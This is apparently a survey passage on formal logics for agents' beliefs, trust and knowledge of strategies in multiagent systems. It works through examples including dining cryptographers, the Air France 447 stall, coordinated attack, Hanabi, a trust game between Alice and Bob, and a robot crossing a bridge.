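In Chen and colleagues' example, a system starts in a working state. At each step it breaks with probability 0.1, and once broken it stays broken. The only agent cannot tell the two states apart. Counting states gives a degree of belief of 1/2 that the system is broken, however reliable it is. The chain's long-run probabilities would be no better. The probability that the system still works after n steps is 0.9^n, which approaches 0, so the agent would be certain that the system is broken even if it had only just started.

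The agent has no memory and no clock, so it does not know how many steps have passed. Chen and colleagues therefore average over all possible numbers of steps, giving n steps the weight (1 − β)β^n, where the discount β satisfies 0 ≤ β < 1. This weight is the probability of exactly n steps if the system always has probability β of taking another step and otherwise stops. The expected number of steps is β/(1 − β).

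For the two states, this gives:

weight of "working" = (1 − β)(1 + 0.9β + (0.9β)² + …) = (1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β)

weight of "broken" = 1 − (1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β) = 0.1β/(1 − 0.9β)

Since the agent cannot rule out either state, the second weight is its degree of belief that the system is broken. In general, an agent's degree of belief in φ is the total weight of the indistinguishable states in which φ holds, divided by the total weight of all the indistinguishable states.

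With β = 0.5, the agent expects one step to have passed, and its degree of belief that the system is broken is 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. With β = 0.99, it expects 99 steps to have passed, and its degree of belief is 0.099/0.109, or about 0.91. The system is the same in both cases, so a careless choice of β can produce almost any answer. Chen and colleagues advise choosing β to suit the scenario and the agents' capabilities.

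For an agent with a clock, any β above 0 gives the same degrees of belief. All the states such an agent considers possible at time n carry the same factor (1 − β)β^n, which cancels in the division. On the bridge, the designer therefore needs only the probabilities of the faults. Suppose one robot in a hundred is faulty and half of the faulty ones enter early. Robot 1's degree of belief at time 0 that robot 2 is sound is then 0.99 in both versions of the graph. Its degree of belief in AG(no collision) is 0.99 with one faulty state and 0.995 with two. This remaining difference comes from the formula, which is false in the single faulty state.

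If β is above 0, every reachable state has some weight, so a degree of belief of 1 again means the agent cannot be wrong. If β is 0, only the starting point has weight, so an agent whose system has already broken would be certain that it works.

The infinite sum has a closed form, (1 − β)α(I − βP)^(−1), where α lists the probabilities of the initial states, P is the matrix of transition probabilities and I is the identity matrix. A program can compute it in time proportional to the cube of the number of states. Chen and colleagues timed the calculation on a longer version of the example, a chain of indistinguishable states that ends in a broken one. With β = 0.99, it took 0.13 seconds for 100 states, 10.5 seconds for 1,000, and almost 26 minutes for 10,000.

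### Dining cryptographers

Chen and colleagues tested the counting semantics on the dining cryptographers, a standard example of anonymous communication. Three cryptographers learn that either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether the NSA paid, without revealing which cryptographer paid if one of them did.

Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite of the truth. If none of them paid, the number of "different" announcements is even, because each coin affects two announcements. If one of them paid, the reversed announcement makes the number odd.

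Earlier checks of this protocol tested whether a cryptographer who did not pay learns only that one of the others did. The protocol could pass that test even if the evidence strongly suggested, without proving, that a particular colleague had paid. Chen and colleagues used COGWED to check a stronger property for n cryptographers, which is that whenever an odd number of them announce "different" and cryptographer 1 did not pay, cryptographer 1 believes to degree exactly 1/(n − 1) that each of the others paid. The property holds because, for each possible payer, exactly one combination of the coins hidden from cryptographer 1 fits the announcements. Cryptographer 1 is therefore left with n − 1 possible states, one for each suspect.

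The program Mc-COGWED first finds the states in which a formula such as "cryptographer 2 paid" holds. It then goes through each agent's blocks of indistinguishable states and accepts or rejects each block as a whole, depending on the share of its states in which the formula holds. This takes time polynomial in the size of the model and the formula.

| Cryptographers | Possible global states | Transitions between reachable states | Time in seconds |
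|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 × 10^5 | 96 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 6,912 | 0.51 |
| 12 | 7.98 × 10^22 | 159,744 | 6.19 |
| 16 | 2.12 × 10^30 | 3,342,336 | 443.81 |

The last result is less impressive than the number of possible states makes it look, because the protocol can reach very few of those states. The times in the last column follow the number of transitions more closely. From 12 to 16 cryptographers, the number of transitions grows about 21-fold and the time about 72-fold, so a few more cryptographers would make the problem too large for this prototype.

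The counting semantics ignores how likely each state is, so a protocol can pass a check under it without keeping the payer anonymous. Suppose there are three cryptographers and the coins land heads nine times out of ten. Cryptographer 1 cannot see the coin between the other two. The announcements imply that this coin landed heads if one of them paid, and tails if the other did. If both were equally likely to pay beforehand, cryptographer 1 should be 90% confident that the payer is the one who fits heads. The transition graph is the same as with fair coins, so Mc-COGWED would still compute a degree of 1/2 for each. A designer would have to use the Markov semantics to find this leak.

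Treating a high degree as belief would also reintroduce the contradictions that probability thresholds allow. If one of 16 cryptographers paid and the threshold is 0.9, each of the other 15 believes of every colleague that they did not pay, because the degree is 14/15, but also knows that one of those colleagues did.

### A pilot who does not recognise a stall

Chen and colleagues used the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, which killed everyone on board, to test whether COGWED can find situations in which a person misjudges an automated system. The plane's Pitot tubes, which measure airspeed, had failed, so the pilots received wrong speed readings. The plane later stalled at high altitude, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift, and the pilots did not recognise the stall.

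The model describes the plane by its actual temperature, speed, vertical speed, altitude, attitude (nose up, level or down) and thrust. The pilot's local state contains what the instruments display for all of these except thrust. The pilot also observes whether the autopilot is on and whether the stall warning is active. Sensors can fail and display wrong values. The speed sensor can break because the Pitot tubes freeze at low temperatures, or for other reasons.

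The stall warning is never a false alarm in the model, but it does not sound below 60 knots, even if the plane is stalling. This cutoff prevents spurious warnings during take-off and landing.

A simulation starts with the plane in level flight at 38,000 feet with all sensors working. It then introduces sensor failures and lets the pilot follow the standard procedures. Of 200 million possible states, it reaches about 160,000. Chen and colleagues used the counting semantics on these reachable states, on the grounds that the pilots do not know the failure rates of the components. They checked the following formula:

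EF(stall ∧ B_pilot^(<0.05) stall)

The plane can reach a state in which it is stalling but the pilot's degree of belief in a stall is below 5%. The program found 25 such states in less than 8 seconds. In 5 of them the degree is below 1.5%, so each of these looks the same to the pilot as at least 66 other states.

Those 5 states have the same causes: the Pitot tubes are frozen, the speed readings may be wrong, the nose is up, and the plane is so slow that the stall warning is silent. If the pilot lowers the nose, which is the right response, the plane speeds up and the warning starts again, so the pilot may well conclude that lowering the nose caused the stall.

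Chen and colleagues propose an additional visual indicator that stays active at low speeds. With it, the pilot could distinguish these stalls from more of the harmless states that now look the same, so the lowest degree of belief in any stalling state should rise. They compare this proposal with the accident investigators' recommendation to redesign the main flight display. They do not report checking a model that includes the new indicator.

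The bracketed part of the formula, φ ∧ B_i^(<δ) φ, is a general pattern for failures of situational awareness. It means that φ is true but agent i's degree of belief in φ is below δ. The designer sets δ according to how much doubt is acceptable. If the program finds no such state, then whenever φ is true, agent i believes it with a degree of at least δ. In the bridge example, if the kind of fault is fixed at the start and a faulty robot 2 will enter at time 1, a collision is already inevitable at time 0. Robot 1's degree of belief at time 0 that a collision is inevitable is 1/3, so this state fits the pattern if δ is 0.4 but not if it is 0.3.

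Chen and colleagues stress that their model is not meant to represent the accident accurately. The percentages also don't measure how confident a real pilot would have been, because they depend on how the designer divided continuous quantities into levels (speed has five, for example) and because a state with a broken sensor counts as much as one in which everything works. The five states are still useful to a designer because they describe situations in which the aircraft is stalling but the instruments don't show it.

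Chen and colleagues cite the official accident report for their statement that the pilot's inexperience was the main cause. The legal dispute over responsibility continues. According to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026), a Paris appeals court found Airbus and Air France guilty of corporate manslaughter in May 2026. Both companies said they would appeal (Newsday, 2026).

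### Trust in another agent

COGWED uses the same probabilities for every agent, so agents differ in their degrees of belief only if they observe different things. But people with the same evidence often disagree about how much to rely on someone. *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019) gives each agent its own estimate of what the others want and intend. Its logic, PRTL*, defines trust in terms of these estimates.

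Each agent in these models has goals and one current intention, which determines how it acts. Other agents cannot observe its goals or its intention. Agent A has a prior probability for each goal and intention that agent B might adopt. A remembers everything it has observed and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for the possible histories of the system. A's degree of belief in a statement about the future is the average probability of that statement over these histories.

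Their example is a game in which Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. Alice can keep her money or invest it with Bob, who then turns the 15 dollars into 40. He can share this equally or keep it all. Alice is either active, in which case she invests with probability 0.9, or passive, in which case she invests with probability 0.3. Bob initially gives a probability of 2/3 to her being active. If she invests, it rises to

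(2/3 × 0.9)/(2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.3) = 6/7, or about 0.86.

Bob is either an opportunist, who always keeps the money, or an investor, who shares it if his degree of belief that Alice is active is above 0.7. If he is an investor, Alice's investment raises this degree above 0.7, so he shares the money. The program derives Bob's choice of intention from conditions like this one, so it has to compute his beliefs before it can work out what he will do.

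Huang and colleagues distinguish two forms of trust, following Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory of social trust. Competence trust concerns what B is able to do, and disposition trust concerns what B is willing to do. The table compares both with belief, and its last column applies the definitions to an example in which robot 1 assigns a probability of 0.9 to robot 2 being sound and expects a faulty robot to enter early half the time.

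| Attitude of A | What A averages over the possible histories | Alice, about Bob sharing after she invests | Robot 1, about robot 2 waiting until time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence trust | The probability of success if B adopts the best intention open to it | 1 | 1 |
| Disposition trust | The probability of success under the worst intention that B might actually adopt | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| Belief | The probability of success, using A's own estimate of B's intentions | 3/8 | 0.95 |

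Alice is certain that Bob can share, because both types can. She thinks he is equally likely to be an investor or an opportunist, and only an investor would share, so her disposition trust is 1/2. Her belief is lower, at 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, because she mistakenly thinks that even an investor shares only three times out of four. Robot 1's disposition trust is lower than its belief, because disposition trust is computed as if a faulty robot will do the worst thing it might do.

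Alice's disposition trust depends on how an investor really chooses, which she does not know. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using her own estimate would arguably be more realistic. They keep the simpler definition to avoid estimates about estimates when one agent reasons about another's trust. Disposition trust therefore combines Alice's uncertainty about Bob's type with the designer's knowledge of each type, so a designer who wants to predict whether Alice will rely on Bob should also check her belief.

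Huang and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every model and every PRTL* formula, whether the formula holds in the model, even if the formulas concern the beliefs of only one agent. An agent's belief is a probability distribution over histories, and each observation can change it, so a finite system can lead to infinitely many different beliefs. The proof shows that a program that could search through all of them could also decide whether a given probabilistic automaton accepts some input with at least a given probability, which is known to be undecidable.

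They identify three restricted versions that a program can decide:

| Version | Main restrictions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| BPRTL* | Formulas look only a fixed number of steps ahead, without "always" or "until", and beliefs about beliefs have limited depth | PSPACE-hard, and solvable in exponential time |
| PRTL*₁ | "Always" and "until" are allowed, but only one agent's beliefs, without nesting. Intentions do not depend on beliefs, and beliefs must settle down as the system repeats itself | PSPACE-complete |
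| PQRTL*₁ | Only formulas of the form "whenever ψ holds, the agent will, with a probability above or below a given bound, eventually become certain of ψ", where ψ stays true once it is true | Polynomial time |

The version that runs in polynomial time is narrow but useful for detecting faults. It can express, for example, that whenever there has been a collision, the control centre will become certain of it with probability at least 0.99. Huang and colleagues leave building a model checker to future work and recommend starting with BPRTL*, because it requires only finitely many histories of limited length. Such histories are enough for the bridge, where everything happens within two steps. But BPRTL* cannot express the belief that a system that runs indefinitely will never have a collision.

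### Merging what agents believe

The group operator in COGWED combines what the members can distinguish, so it cannot describe a group whose members hold conflicting beliefs. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) start instead from belief bases, the lists of sentences that agents store. They give each stored sentence a whole-number weight and merge the bases of a group by adding up the weights. The group believes φ with strength k if φ still follows after removing any sentences whose total weight is at most k. Unlike a degree of belief, this strength is a whole number, and it measures how much information the group could lose and still conclude φ.

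In their example, four members of a committee decide whether a project should go on a list of those worth funding. They agree that it should if and only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Each member stores this rule. The weights below are chosen for illustration:

| Member | Weight of the rule | Opinion | Weight of the opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | The idea is innovative | 4 |
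| Bob | 3 | The team is strong | 2 |
| Cath | 3 | The idea is not innovative | 2 |
| John | 3 | The team is not strong | 2 |

Ann and Bob together conclude that the project should be on the list. This conclusion depends on both opinions and the rule, so removing Bob's opinion, which has a weight of 2, is enough to undermine it. Its strength is therefore 1. Cath and John conclude the opposite. Either of their opinions is enough on its own, so blocking this conclusion requires removing both, which have a total weight of 4. Its strength is therefore 3.

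Taken together, the four members' opinions are inconsistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure the disagreement in a group by the smallest weight that must be removed to make its beliefs consistent. Here it is 4, because removing Cath's opinion settles the dispute about the idea and removing either Bob's or John's settles the one about the team. Up to strength 3, the committee believes everything, including contradictions, so only stronger beliefs are informative. "The idea is innovative" has strength 5, because its negation conflicts with Ann's opinion and with either Bob's or John's. "The project should be on the list" and its negation both have strength 3. The committee therefore leans towards believing that the idea is innovative, but has no view on whether to list the project.

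These numbers do not change if the designer splits a state into several, since the strength of a belief depends only on the least implausible state in which it is false. They do depend on the wording of the bases, because an agent that stores a sentence and a logically equivalent variant counts both. The designer also has to supply the weights. Like the logic of de Lima and colleagues, this one has no temporal operators. Lorini and Rozplokhas prove that deciding whether a given formula is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, and leave changes in the weighted bases to future work.

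Adding the weights also assumes that the members' information is independent. If two cameras with the same faulty software each report a collision with weight 2, the merged base gives the report a weight of 4, although the second camera adds no evidence.

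## Beliefs about other agents' strategies, in coordination and deception

A system's behaviour depends on its agents' strategies, so a belief about that behaviour is partly a belief about strategies. On the bridge, robot 1 cannot tell at time 0 whether the crossing is safe, because it does not know whether robot 2's strategy is to enter at time 2 (runs r1 and r2) or at time 1 (run r3).

### What agents can bring about

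The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in coalition A have strategies that together ensure φ, whatever the other agents do. It comes from alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) describes as a generalisation of branching-time logic. At time 0 in r2, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩F(collision) is true because robot 2 is faulty and could enter early. This is a stronger claim than EF(collision). If robot 1 could choose to stay off the bridge, a collision would still be possible in r2, but robot 2 could no longer ensure one by itself.

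An agent can act only on information it has, so a strategy it can carry out must prescribe the same action in all situations it cannot tell apart. In matching pennies, player 1 secretly lays a coin heads or tails up, and player 2 then does the same with another coin. After player 1's move, player 2 knows that one of its two actions would make the coins match, but not which one. Naumov and Yuan (2021), in *Intelligence in strategic games*, say that an agent has a know-how strategy only if it has a strategy, knows that it has one, and knows what the strategy is. Robot 2 has a know-how strategy for avoiding a collision, which is to enter at time 2. In r2 it also has a strategy for causing one, but it does not know this, because it cannot tell r2 from r1.

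### Informed and uninformed agents

A model checker working out what robot 1 knows must either include or exclude runs in which robot 2 departs from its strategy. Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Reasoning about Knowledge and Strategies under Hierarchical Information*, distinguish two semantics for this. Under uninformed semantics, agents do not know each other's strategies, so the checker includes every run that fits the agent's observations. Under informed semantics, all agents know all strategies, so the checker also excludes runs that do not follow those strategies.

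The difference determines whether robot 1 knows it can cross safely. At time 0 in r1 or r2, an uninformed robot 1 does not know G(no collision), because it cannot rule out r3. If it knows that robot 2's strategy is to enter at time 2, it can rule out r3, so K_1 G(no collision) is true before robot 1 drives onto the bridge. Robot 1 still does not know whether robot 2 is sound, but it does not need to know that to cross. In r3, an informed robot 1 would know a collision is coming.

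Hearing another agent announce its strategy is not enough to be informed of it. If robot 2 promised by radio to enter at time 2, robot 1 could rule out r3 only if promises were kept in every run.

Neither assumption suits every system. Maubert and Murano note that agents that cooperate and communicate may share their strategies, but components of a distributed system often receive only their own. In *Public and Private Affairs in Strategic Reasoning*, Fijalkow, Maubert and colleagues (2022) add that a person working with a robot may not tell it their strategy, or even know it themselves.

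### Strategies as part of the state

Huang and van der Meyden let a designer use both assumptions in one formula. They add each agent's strategy to the global state and keep it fixed throughout a run. The operator D_{i,σ(j)}, where σ(j) is j's strategy, expresses what i could deduce if it knew that strategy. D_{i,σ(j)} φ is true if φ holds at every point where i's local state and j's strategy are the same as at the actual point. At time 0 in r2, K_1 G(no collision) is therefore false but D_{1,σ(2)} G(no collision) is true. Agent i knows j's strategy if j has the same strategy at every point i considers possible.

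Storing strategies in the state also changes which continuations count as possible. Runs r2 and r3 originally have the same global state at time 0, so EF(collision) is true in r2. If the state includes robot 2's strategy, the two runs differ from the start and EF(collision) is false in r2. The formula now means that a collision can happen given the strategies the agents have already chosen.

Knowledge of strategies can be decisive in computer security. In an example from Huang and van der Meyden, a sender has a secret bit s. An encryption program combines s with a key bit k and puts the result on a public channel. The receiver sees the key and the channel, while an attacker sees only the channel. At each step the program can send either s ⊕ k, which is 0 if s and k are equal and 1 if they differ, or the opposite bit.

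| Program's strategy | Bit on the channel | Attacker who knows the strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Always send s ⊕ k | s if k = 0, the opposite of s if k = 1 | learns nothing, because either value of s fits |
| Send s ⊕ k if k = 0, and the opposite bit if k = 1 | always s | reads the secret |

Suppose the program follows the strategy in the second row, but the model allows every strategy that the program's observations permit. An attacker who does not know the strategy never knows anything about s, even though s itself is on the channel, because the program might be using the safe strategy. A check of the attacker's plain knowledge would therefore pass. But an attacker who has planted a virus in the encryption program does know the strategy, so the designer should check what the attacker can deduce from the channel and the strategy together. The receiver also needs to know the strategy, because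 even with the key it cannot recover s unless it knows which of the two bits the program sends.

### Choosing whose strategies each agent knows

In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies* (Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues, 2021), the designer lists, for each agent, the agents whose strategies it knows. The paper uses Strategy Logic, a language that can name strategies and quantify over them. In matching pennies, if player 1's list includes player 2, player 1 knows at the end whether the coins match, although it never sees player 2's coin. To know the result before anyone moves, player 1 must also know its own strategy. If player 2 knows player 1's strategy, it can ensure that the coins match, which it could not do otherwise.

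They also found an inconsistency in earlier versions of Strategy Logic with knowledge. In these versions, player 1's knowledge depends on every past that fits its observations, including pasts that the players' actual strategies would rule out, as if player 1 did not know those strategies. But in each of these pasts, all players then continue with their actual strategies, as if player 1 did know them. Before the game there is only one possible past, so player 1 counts as knowing whether the coins will match. After the game it cannot rule out either of player 2's moves, so it no longer knows whether they matched, even though it has perfect recall.

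On the bridge, this inconsistency would hide the danger. At time 0 in r2, the checker would include both the case where robot 2 is sound and the case where it is faulty, but in both, robot 2 would follow its actual strategy of entering at time 2. The checker would then report that an uninformed robot 1 knows the crossing is safe. Belardinelli and colleagues correct this by also varying the strategies that the agent does not know. Their solution covers agents that keep one strategy throughout. If agents can change strategy, the designer would have to decide whether knowing a strategy means knowing only the current one or also the earlier ones.

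### Knowing who knows a strategy

Such a list does not specify whether agents know what is on each other's lists. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2025) uses sequences of agents to specify this. The sequence ba means that b knows a's strategy, and aba means that a knows that b knows it. The designer can include sequences up to any length, or all of them if a strategy is common knowledge.

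Their main example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other hints. Each stack of cards has to start with a 1, followed by a 2. Player a sees that b holds a 1 and that c, who plays after b, holds a 2. Player a could tell b about the 1, but telling c about the 2 saves a hint if b then works out that it holds a 1.

Suppose a's strategy is to give c the hint if b has a 1, and otherwise to tell b that b has no 1s. When b hears the hint to c, it can infer that it has a 1 if it knows this strategy, but otherwise it learns nothing about its own card. So a needs to know that b knows the strategy before it can safely give c the hint. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b does (ba but not aba), b would draw the right conclusion, but a could not count on it.

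In this framework an agent may also fail to know that it does not know something, because it need not rule out situations in which it has more information about strategies. Axiom 5 therefore fails in general, but it holds when all strategies are common knowledge.

Sierra Miranda and Studer then consider consensus, in which two agents must agree on one of their input values. They count a value as agreed only if it is common knowledge. In their scenario, agent a has input 0 and agent b has input 1, and both inputs are already common knowledge. Agent a's strategy is to choose the smaller value, so it chooses 0, but b cannot observe the choice.

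If b does not know a's strategy, b considers it possible that a has chosen the larger value, so b does not know that a has chosen 0. If b knows the strategy but a does not know that b knows it, a considers it possible that b is uncertain about the choice, so a does not know that b knows the choice. The same argument applies at every further level, so the choice is common knowledge if and only if the strategy is.

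The proof depends on b being unable to observe a's choice. If the agents' shared model specified that both of them see the choice, the choice would be common knowledge even if b did not know how a had made it. The usual consensus problem in distributed computing requires the agents to output the same value, but not to have common knowledge of it. The proof therefore does not show that every consensus protocol requires common knowledge of strategies.

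### Acting only when a condition holds

Common knowledge is necessary when agents must act at exactly the same time. This follows from Moses's Knowledge of Preconditions Principle, under which an agent must know whatever has to be true for it to act. The principle holds if an agent's local state determines its actions. If such an agent performs an action, it also performs it at every point it cannot distinguish from the actual one. Any condition the action requires is therefore true at all those points, which means the agent knows it.

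A sound robot 2 may enter the bridge only if robot 1 will be out of the way. Robot 2 has no sensor for robot 1, but it has a clock, and in every run where robot 2 has not entered early, robot 1 is off the bridge at time 2. So robot 2 knows that it can enter then. If the designer added a run in which robot 1 breaks down on the bridge, robot 2 would no longer know this, and it would need a sensor or a message from robot 1 to follow the rule.

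When two agents each act only if the other does, the principle applies repeatedly. In the standard example, the coordinated attack problem, two generals camp on opposite sides of an enemy and can win only if they attack at the same time. They have no prior plan, and they communicate through messengers whom the enemy may capture. Neither will attack unless both do, and neither will attack if no message has got through.

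If general A sends a plan and it arrives, B knows the plan, but A does not know that B has it. If B's reply arrives, A knows that B knows the plan, but B does not know that the reply got through. Each successful message adds one level of knowledge. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, prove that common knowledge is impossible to attain when communication is not guaranteed. For generals with a shared clock, the argument runs as follows:

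1. Suppose the generals attack at time t in run r. Because each attacks only if both do, each must know that both are attacking. This is true of every attack, so the fact that both know it is also a necessary condition, and both must know that too. Continuing in this way, the attack must be common knowledge.
2. Take the last message that arrived before t, and suppose A sent it. There is another run in which everything is the same up to that message, but the enemy captures the messenger and every later one. Since A received nothing after sending the message in either run, it has the same local state in both at time t.
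3. This second run has one successful message fewer. Repeat step 2, with B as the sender where necessary, until no message gets through. This gives a chain of runs, each of which one of the generals cannot tell from the next at time t.
4. Anything that is common knowledge at time t in r is true in every run of the chain. But in the last run no message gets through, so nobody attacks. The attack is therefore not common knowledge in r, which contradicts step 1.

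So the generals never attack, however many messages arrive. If it were already common knowledge that both would attack at dawn, they would need only accurate clocks. The bridge robots are in this position, because they share a clock and the protocol for sound robots is part of the model. A designer who installs the same rules in all agents can give them common knowledge that they could not achieve later over an unreliable channel.

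### Weaker forms of agreement

Many tasks do not require agents to act at the same moment, so they do not require common knowledge. In the table, "everyone" includes all the agents that have to act.

| Task | Sufficient knowledge or belief | Communication that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Act at the same moment | Common knowledge | Messages that arrive by a known deadline on a shared clock |
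| Act within a period of length ε | Everyone comes to know the plan within such a period, everyone comes to know *this* within such a period, and so on | Messages that arrive within ε, even without a shared clock |
| All act sooner or later | Everyone will eventually know the plan, everyone will eventually know *this*, and so on | Messages that always arrive, with no deadline |
| Act only after another agent has finished | Knowledge that the other agent has finished | One message that arrives |
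| Usually act together | A high degree of belief that the other will act | Messages that usually arrive |

More time does not help if any message may be lost, even when the generals require only that if one attacks, the other eventually will too. In any run where both attack, we can remove the last message that arrived before the attacks, along with everything after it. The sender cannot tell the difference and still attacks, so the receiver must eventually attack too. Repeating this leads to a run in which the generals attack although no message has arrived, which they have ruled out.

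Accepting a small risk does help. Suppose A attacks at dawn and sends one messenger, who gets through 99 times out of 100, and B attacks if the message arrives. When it arrives, B knows that both will attack, while A believes it to degree 0.99. A will attack alone one time in a hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful a lone attack would be.

### Working out strategies from rationality

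Agents often can't see each other's strategies but can partly predict them by assuming that the others act sensibly. Game theorists usually assume common belief in rationality, meaning that all agents are rational, believe that all are rational, believe that all believe this, and so on. *Uncommon Belief in Rationality* (Shi and Naumov, 2024) replaces this assumption with a graph that can represent mistaken and one-sided beliefs. Each node stands for a rational agent. An arrow from a to b means that a believes b is rational, and longer paths represent beliefs about beliefs. Irrational agents have no node and may do anything.

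In their example, three players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10 and try to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average of the other two numbers. Players a and b are adults, and c is a gifted child. The adults believe they are both rational but c is not. Player c is rational and knows what the adults believe. The graph has arrows from a to b, from b to a, and from c to both adults, but none to c.

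A rational player rules out any number if another one is better against every combination of choices it thinks the others might make. In the first round, the others might choose any numbers, so a player's target is at most two-thirds of 10, or about 6.7. A choice of 7 is therefore always better than 8, 9 or 10. In each later round, the players use what they believe the others have ruled out:

| Round | Choices left for a and b | Choices left for c | Choices left for everyone under common belief in rationality |
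|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–7 | 1–7 | 1–7 |
| 2 | 1–6 | 1–5 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 1–5 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| 4 | 1–5 | 1–3 | 1–2 |
| 5 | 1–5 | 1–3 | 1 |

The adults stop at 5 because they think c might still choose 10. If the other adult chooses at most 5, a's target is at most two-thirds of 7.5, which is 5. Player c knows that neither adult will choose more than 5, so its target is at most about 3.3, and it rules out everything above 3.

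If c did not realise that the adults underestimate it, it would assume common belief in rationality and choose 1. In the graph for this case, c's arrows lead to two extra nodes, for versions of a and b that exist only in c's mind. If the real adults both chose 5, c would have done better with 3. The adults make the same choices in both cases. Shi and Naumov prove that an agent will make the same choices in every game exactly when it has the same beliefs about who is rational, beliefs about those beliefs, and so on. So nobody could tell from the adults' choices whether c is really rational.

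Believing that another agent is rational usually narrows down its possible strategies without identifying the one it will use. To use this belief, an agent must also know the other agent's goals. On the bridge, believing that robot 2 is rational would not help robot 1 unless robot 1 also knew that robot 2 had the goal of avoiding a collision and was able to wait.

### Deception

An agent that can influence what others believe about it may be able to mislead them. A first attempt to express this is the formula

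⟨⟨j⟩⟩F(¬φ ∧ B_i φ)

which means that agent j has a strategy by which φ will at some point be false while agent i believes it. Let j be robot 2, let i be the trusting robot 1, and let φ be "robot 2 is sound". At time 0 in r2, robot 2 is faulty and robot 1 believes that it is sound, so the formula is true.

But the false belief exists before robot 2 acts, so every strategy satisfies the formula, even entering early, which reveals the fault at time 1. The formula is more informative with G in place of F, because it then means that robot 2 can keep robot 1 mistaken for the whole run. This version is also true at time 0 in r2, but only because robot 2 can enter at time 2. If robot 1 knew this strategy, it would know that the crossing is safe, but it would still be wrong about robot 2, because a sound robot 2 follows the same strategy.

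Knowledge of strategies does protect an agent against some lies. Suppose a different robot 1 starts out suspicious and thinks robot 2 is probably faulty. Robot 2 is indeed faulty, and its strategy is to send the message "I am sound" whatever its condition. If robot 1 knows this strategy, the message rules out nothing and robot 1 remains suspicious. Suppose instead that robot 1 ranks the possibilities as follows, from most to least plausible:

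1. Robot 2 is faulty and honest, so it sends no message.
2. Robot 2 is sound and honest, so it sends the message.
3. Robot 2 is faulty and lies, so it sends the message.

The message rules out the most plausible possibility, and robot 1 now believes that robot 2 is sound. If robot 1's model had no lying robots, robot 1 could not consider the true explanation, just like an agent that does not suspect a hidden protocol.

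If the original formula is false, j has no strategy that is sure to mislead i about φ, though it might still succeed by luck. If the formula is true, j need not intend to deceive anyone. In r2, robot 2 waits until time 2 just as it does in r1, and it cannot tell whether it is sound. It never knows that robot 1 is mistaken, because until it enters early, its local state also occurs in r1, where robot 1 is right, and once it has entered early, robot 1 can see that it is faulty. The designer can exclude such cases with a stricter formula, ⟨⟨j⟩⟩F K_j(¬φ ∧ B_i φ), which requires j to know that i is mistaken.

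An agent can know about another agent's mistake without causing it. The gifted child knows that the adults underestimate it and chooses its number accordingly, but it has not misled them, and none of its choices would correct their belief before they choose. To find out whether j contributes to i's mistake, the designer can also check whether j has another strategy under which i would not be mistaken.

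Even an agent that knowingly contributes to a mistake may have some other reason for its choice. The encryption program, for example, puts every secret on the channel while the sender believes the secrets are safe. An attacker may have installed this strategy to deceive the sender, or a programmer may have confused the two cases of the key. The strategy and all the runs are the same either way, so no formula about the runs, or about what the agents know and believe in them, can distinguish sabotage from a bug. A designer could use a logic with goals and intentions, such as the PRTL* logic of trust, but would have to include the program's goals in the model.

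## Checking a belief property and reading the result

Once a designer has chosen a model and defined belief, a program can find every state where a belief formula holds. The designer can do this by hand for a system as small as the bridge.

### Labelling the states of the bridge

The transition graph of the bridge has seven global states. Robot 2 is sound in s0, s1 and s2 and faulty in f0, f1 and f2, where the number is the time. The seventh state, c, is the collision. The system starts in s0 or f0.

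The labelling algorithm, which Jamroga and Penczek set out for time and knowledge together, starts with the smallest parts of a formula and works outwards. For K_1 AG(no collision) it takes these steps:

1. Mark the states in which there is a collision. Only c qualifies.
2. Find the states from which a collision is still possible. Start with {c} and add every state that has an arrow into the set. This adds f0. No arrow leads into f0, so the set stops growing at {f0, c}.
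3. Label all the other states with AG(no collision).
4. Group the states in which robot 1 has the same local state. The blocks are {s0, f0}, {s1, f1}, {s2, f2} and {c}.
5. Label a block with K_1 AG(no collision) if all its states received a label in step 3. Only {s1, f1} and {s2, f2} qualify.

| State | Situation | Next states | AG(no collision) | K_1 AG(no collision) | B_1 AG(no collision), trusting robot 1 |
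|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | sound, bridge empty | s1 | true | false | true |
| s1 | sound, robot 1 on the bridge | s2 | true | true | true |
| s2 | sound, robot 2 on the bridge | none | true | true | true |
| f0 | faulty, bridge empty | f1, c | false | false | true |
| f1 | faulty, robot 1 on the bridge | f2 | true | true | true |
| f2 | faulty, robot 2 on the bridge | none | true | true | true |
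| c | faulty, both on the bridge | none | false | false | false |

Robot 1 therefore does not know at either initial state that the crossing is safe. At f0, the witness for this failure is the path from f0 to c. No collision can follow from s0, but robot 1 cannot tell s0 from f0, so the witness at s0 has one more link, from s0 to f0, before the same path.

Only step 5 changes for the last column. The designer lists the states that robot 1 takes seriously in each block, and the program checks those states instead of the whole block. A trusting robot 1 takes only s0 seriously in {s0, f0}, so it believes at f0 that the crossing is safe.

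The algorithm labels states, so it cannot label f0 with G(no collision), which is true in run r2 and false in run r3. This does not matter for knowledge, because if robot 1 cannot rule out a state, it cannot rule out any run that continues from that state. K_1 G(no collision) and K_1 AG(no collision) are therefore true at the same points. The corresponding belief formulas can differ, since a robot that considered r2 plausible but not r3 would believe G(no collision) at time 0 without believing AG(no collision).

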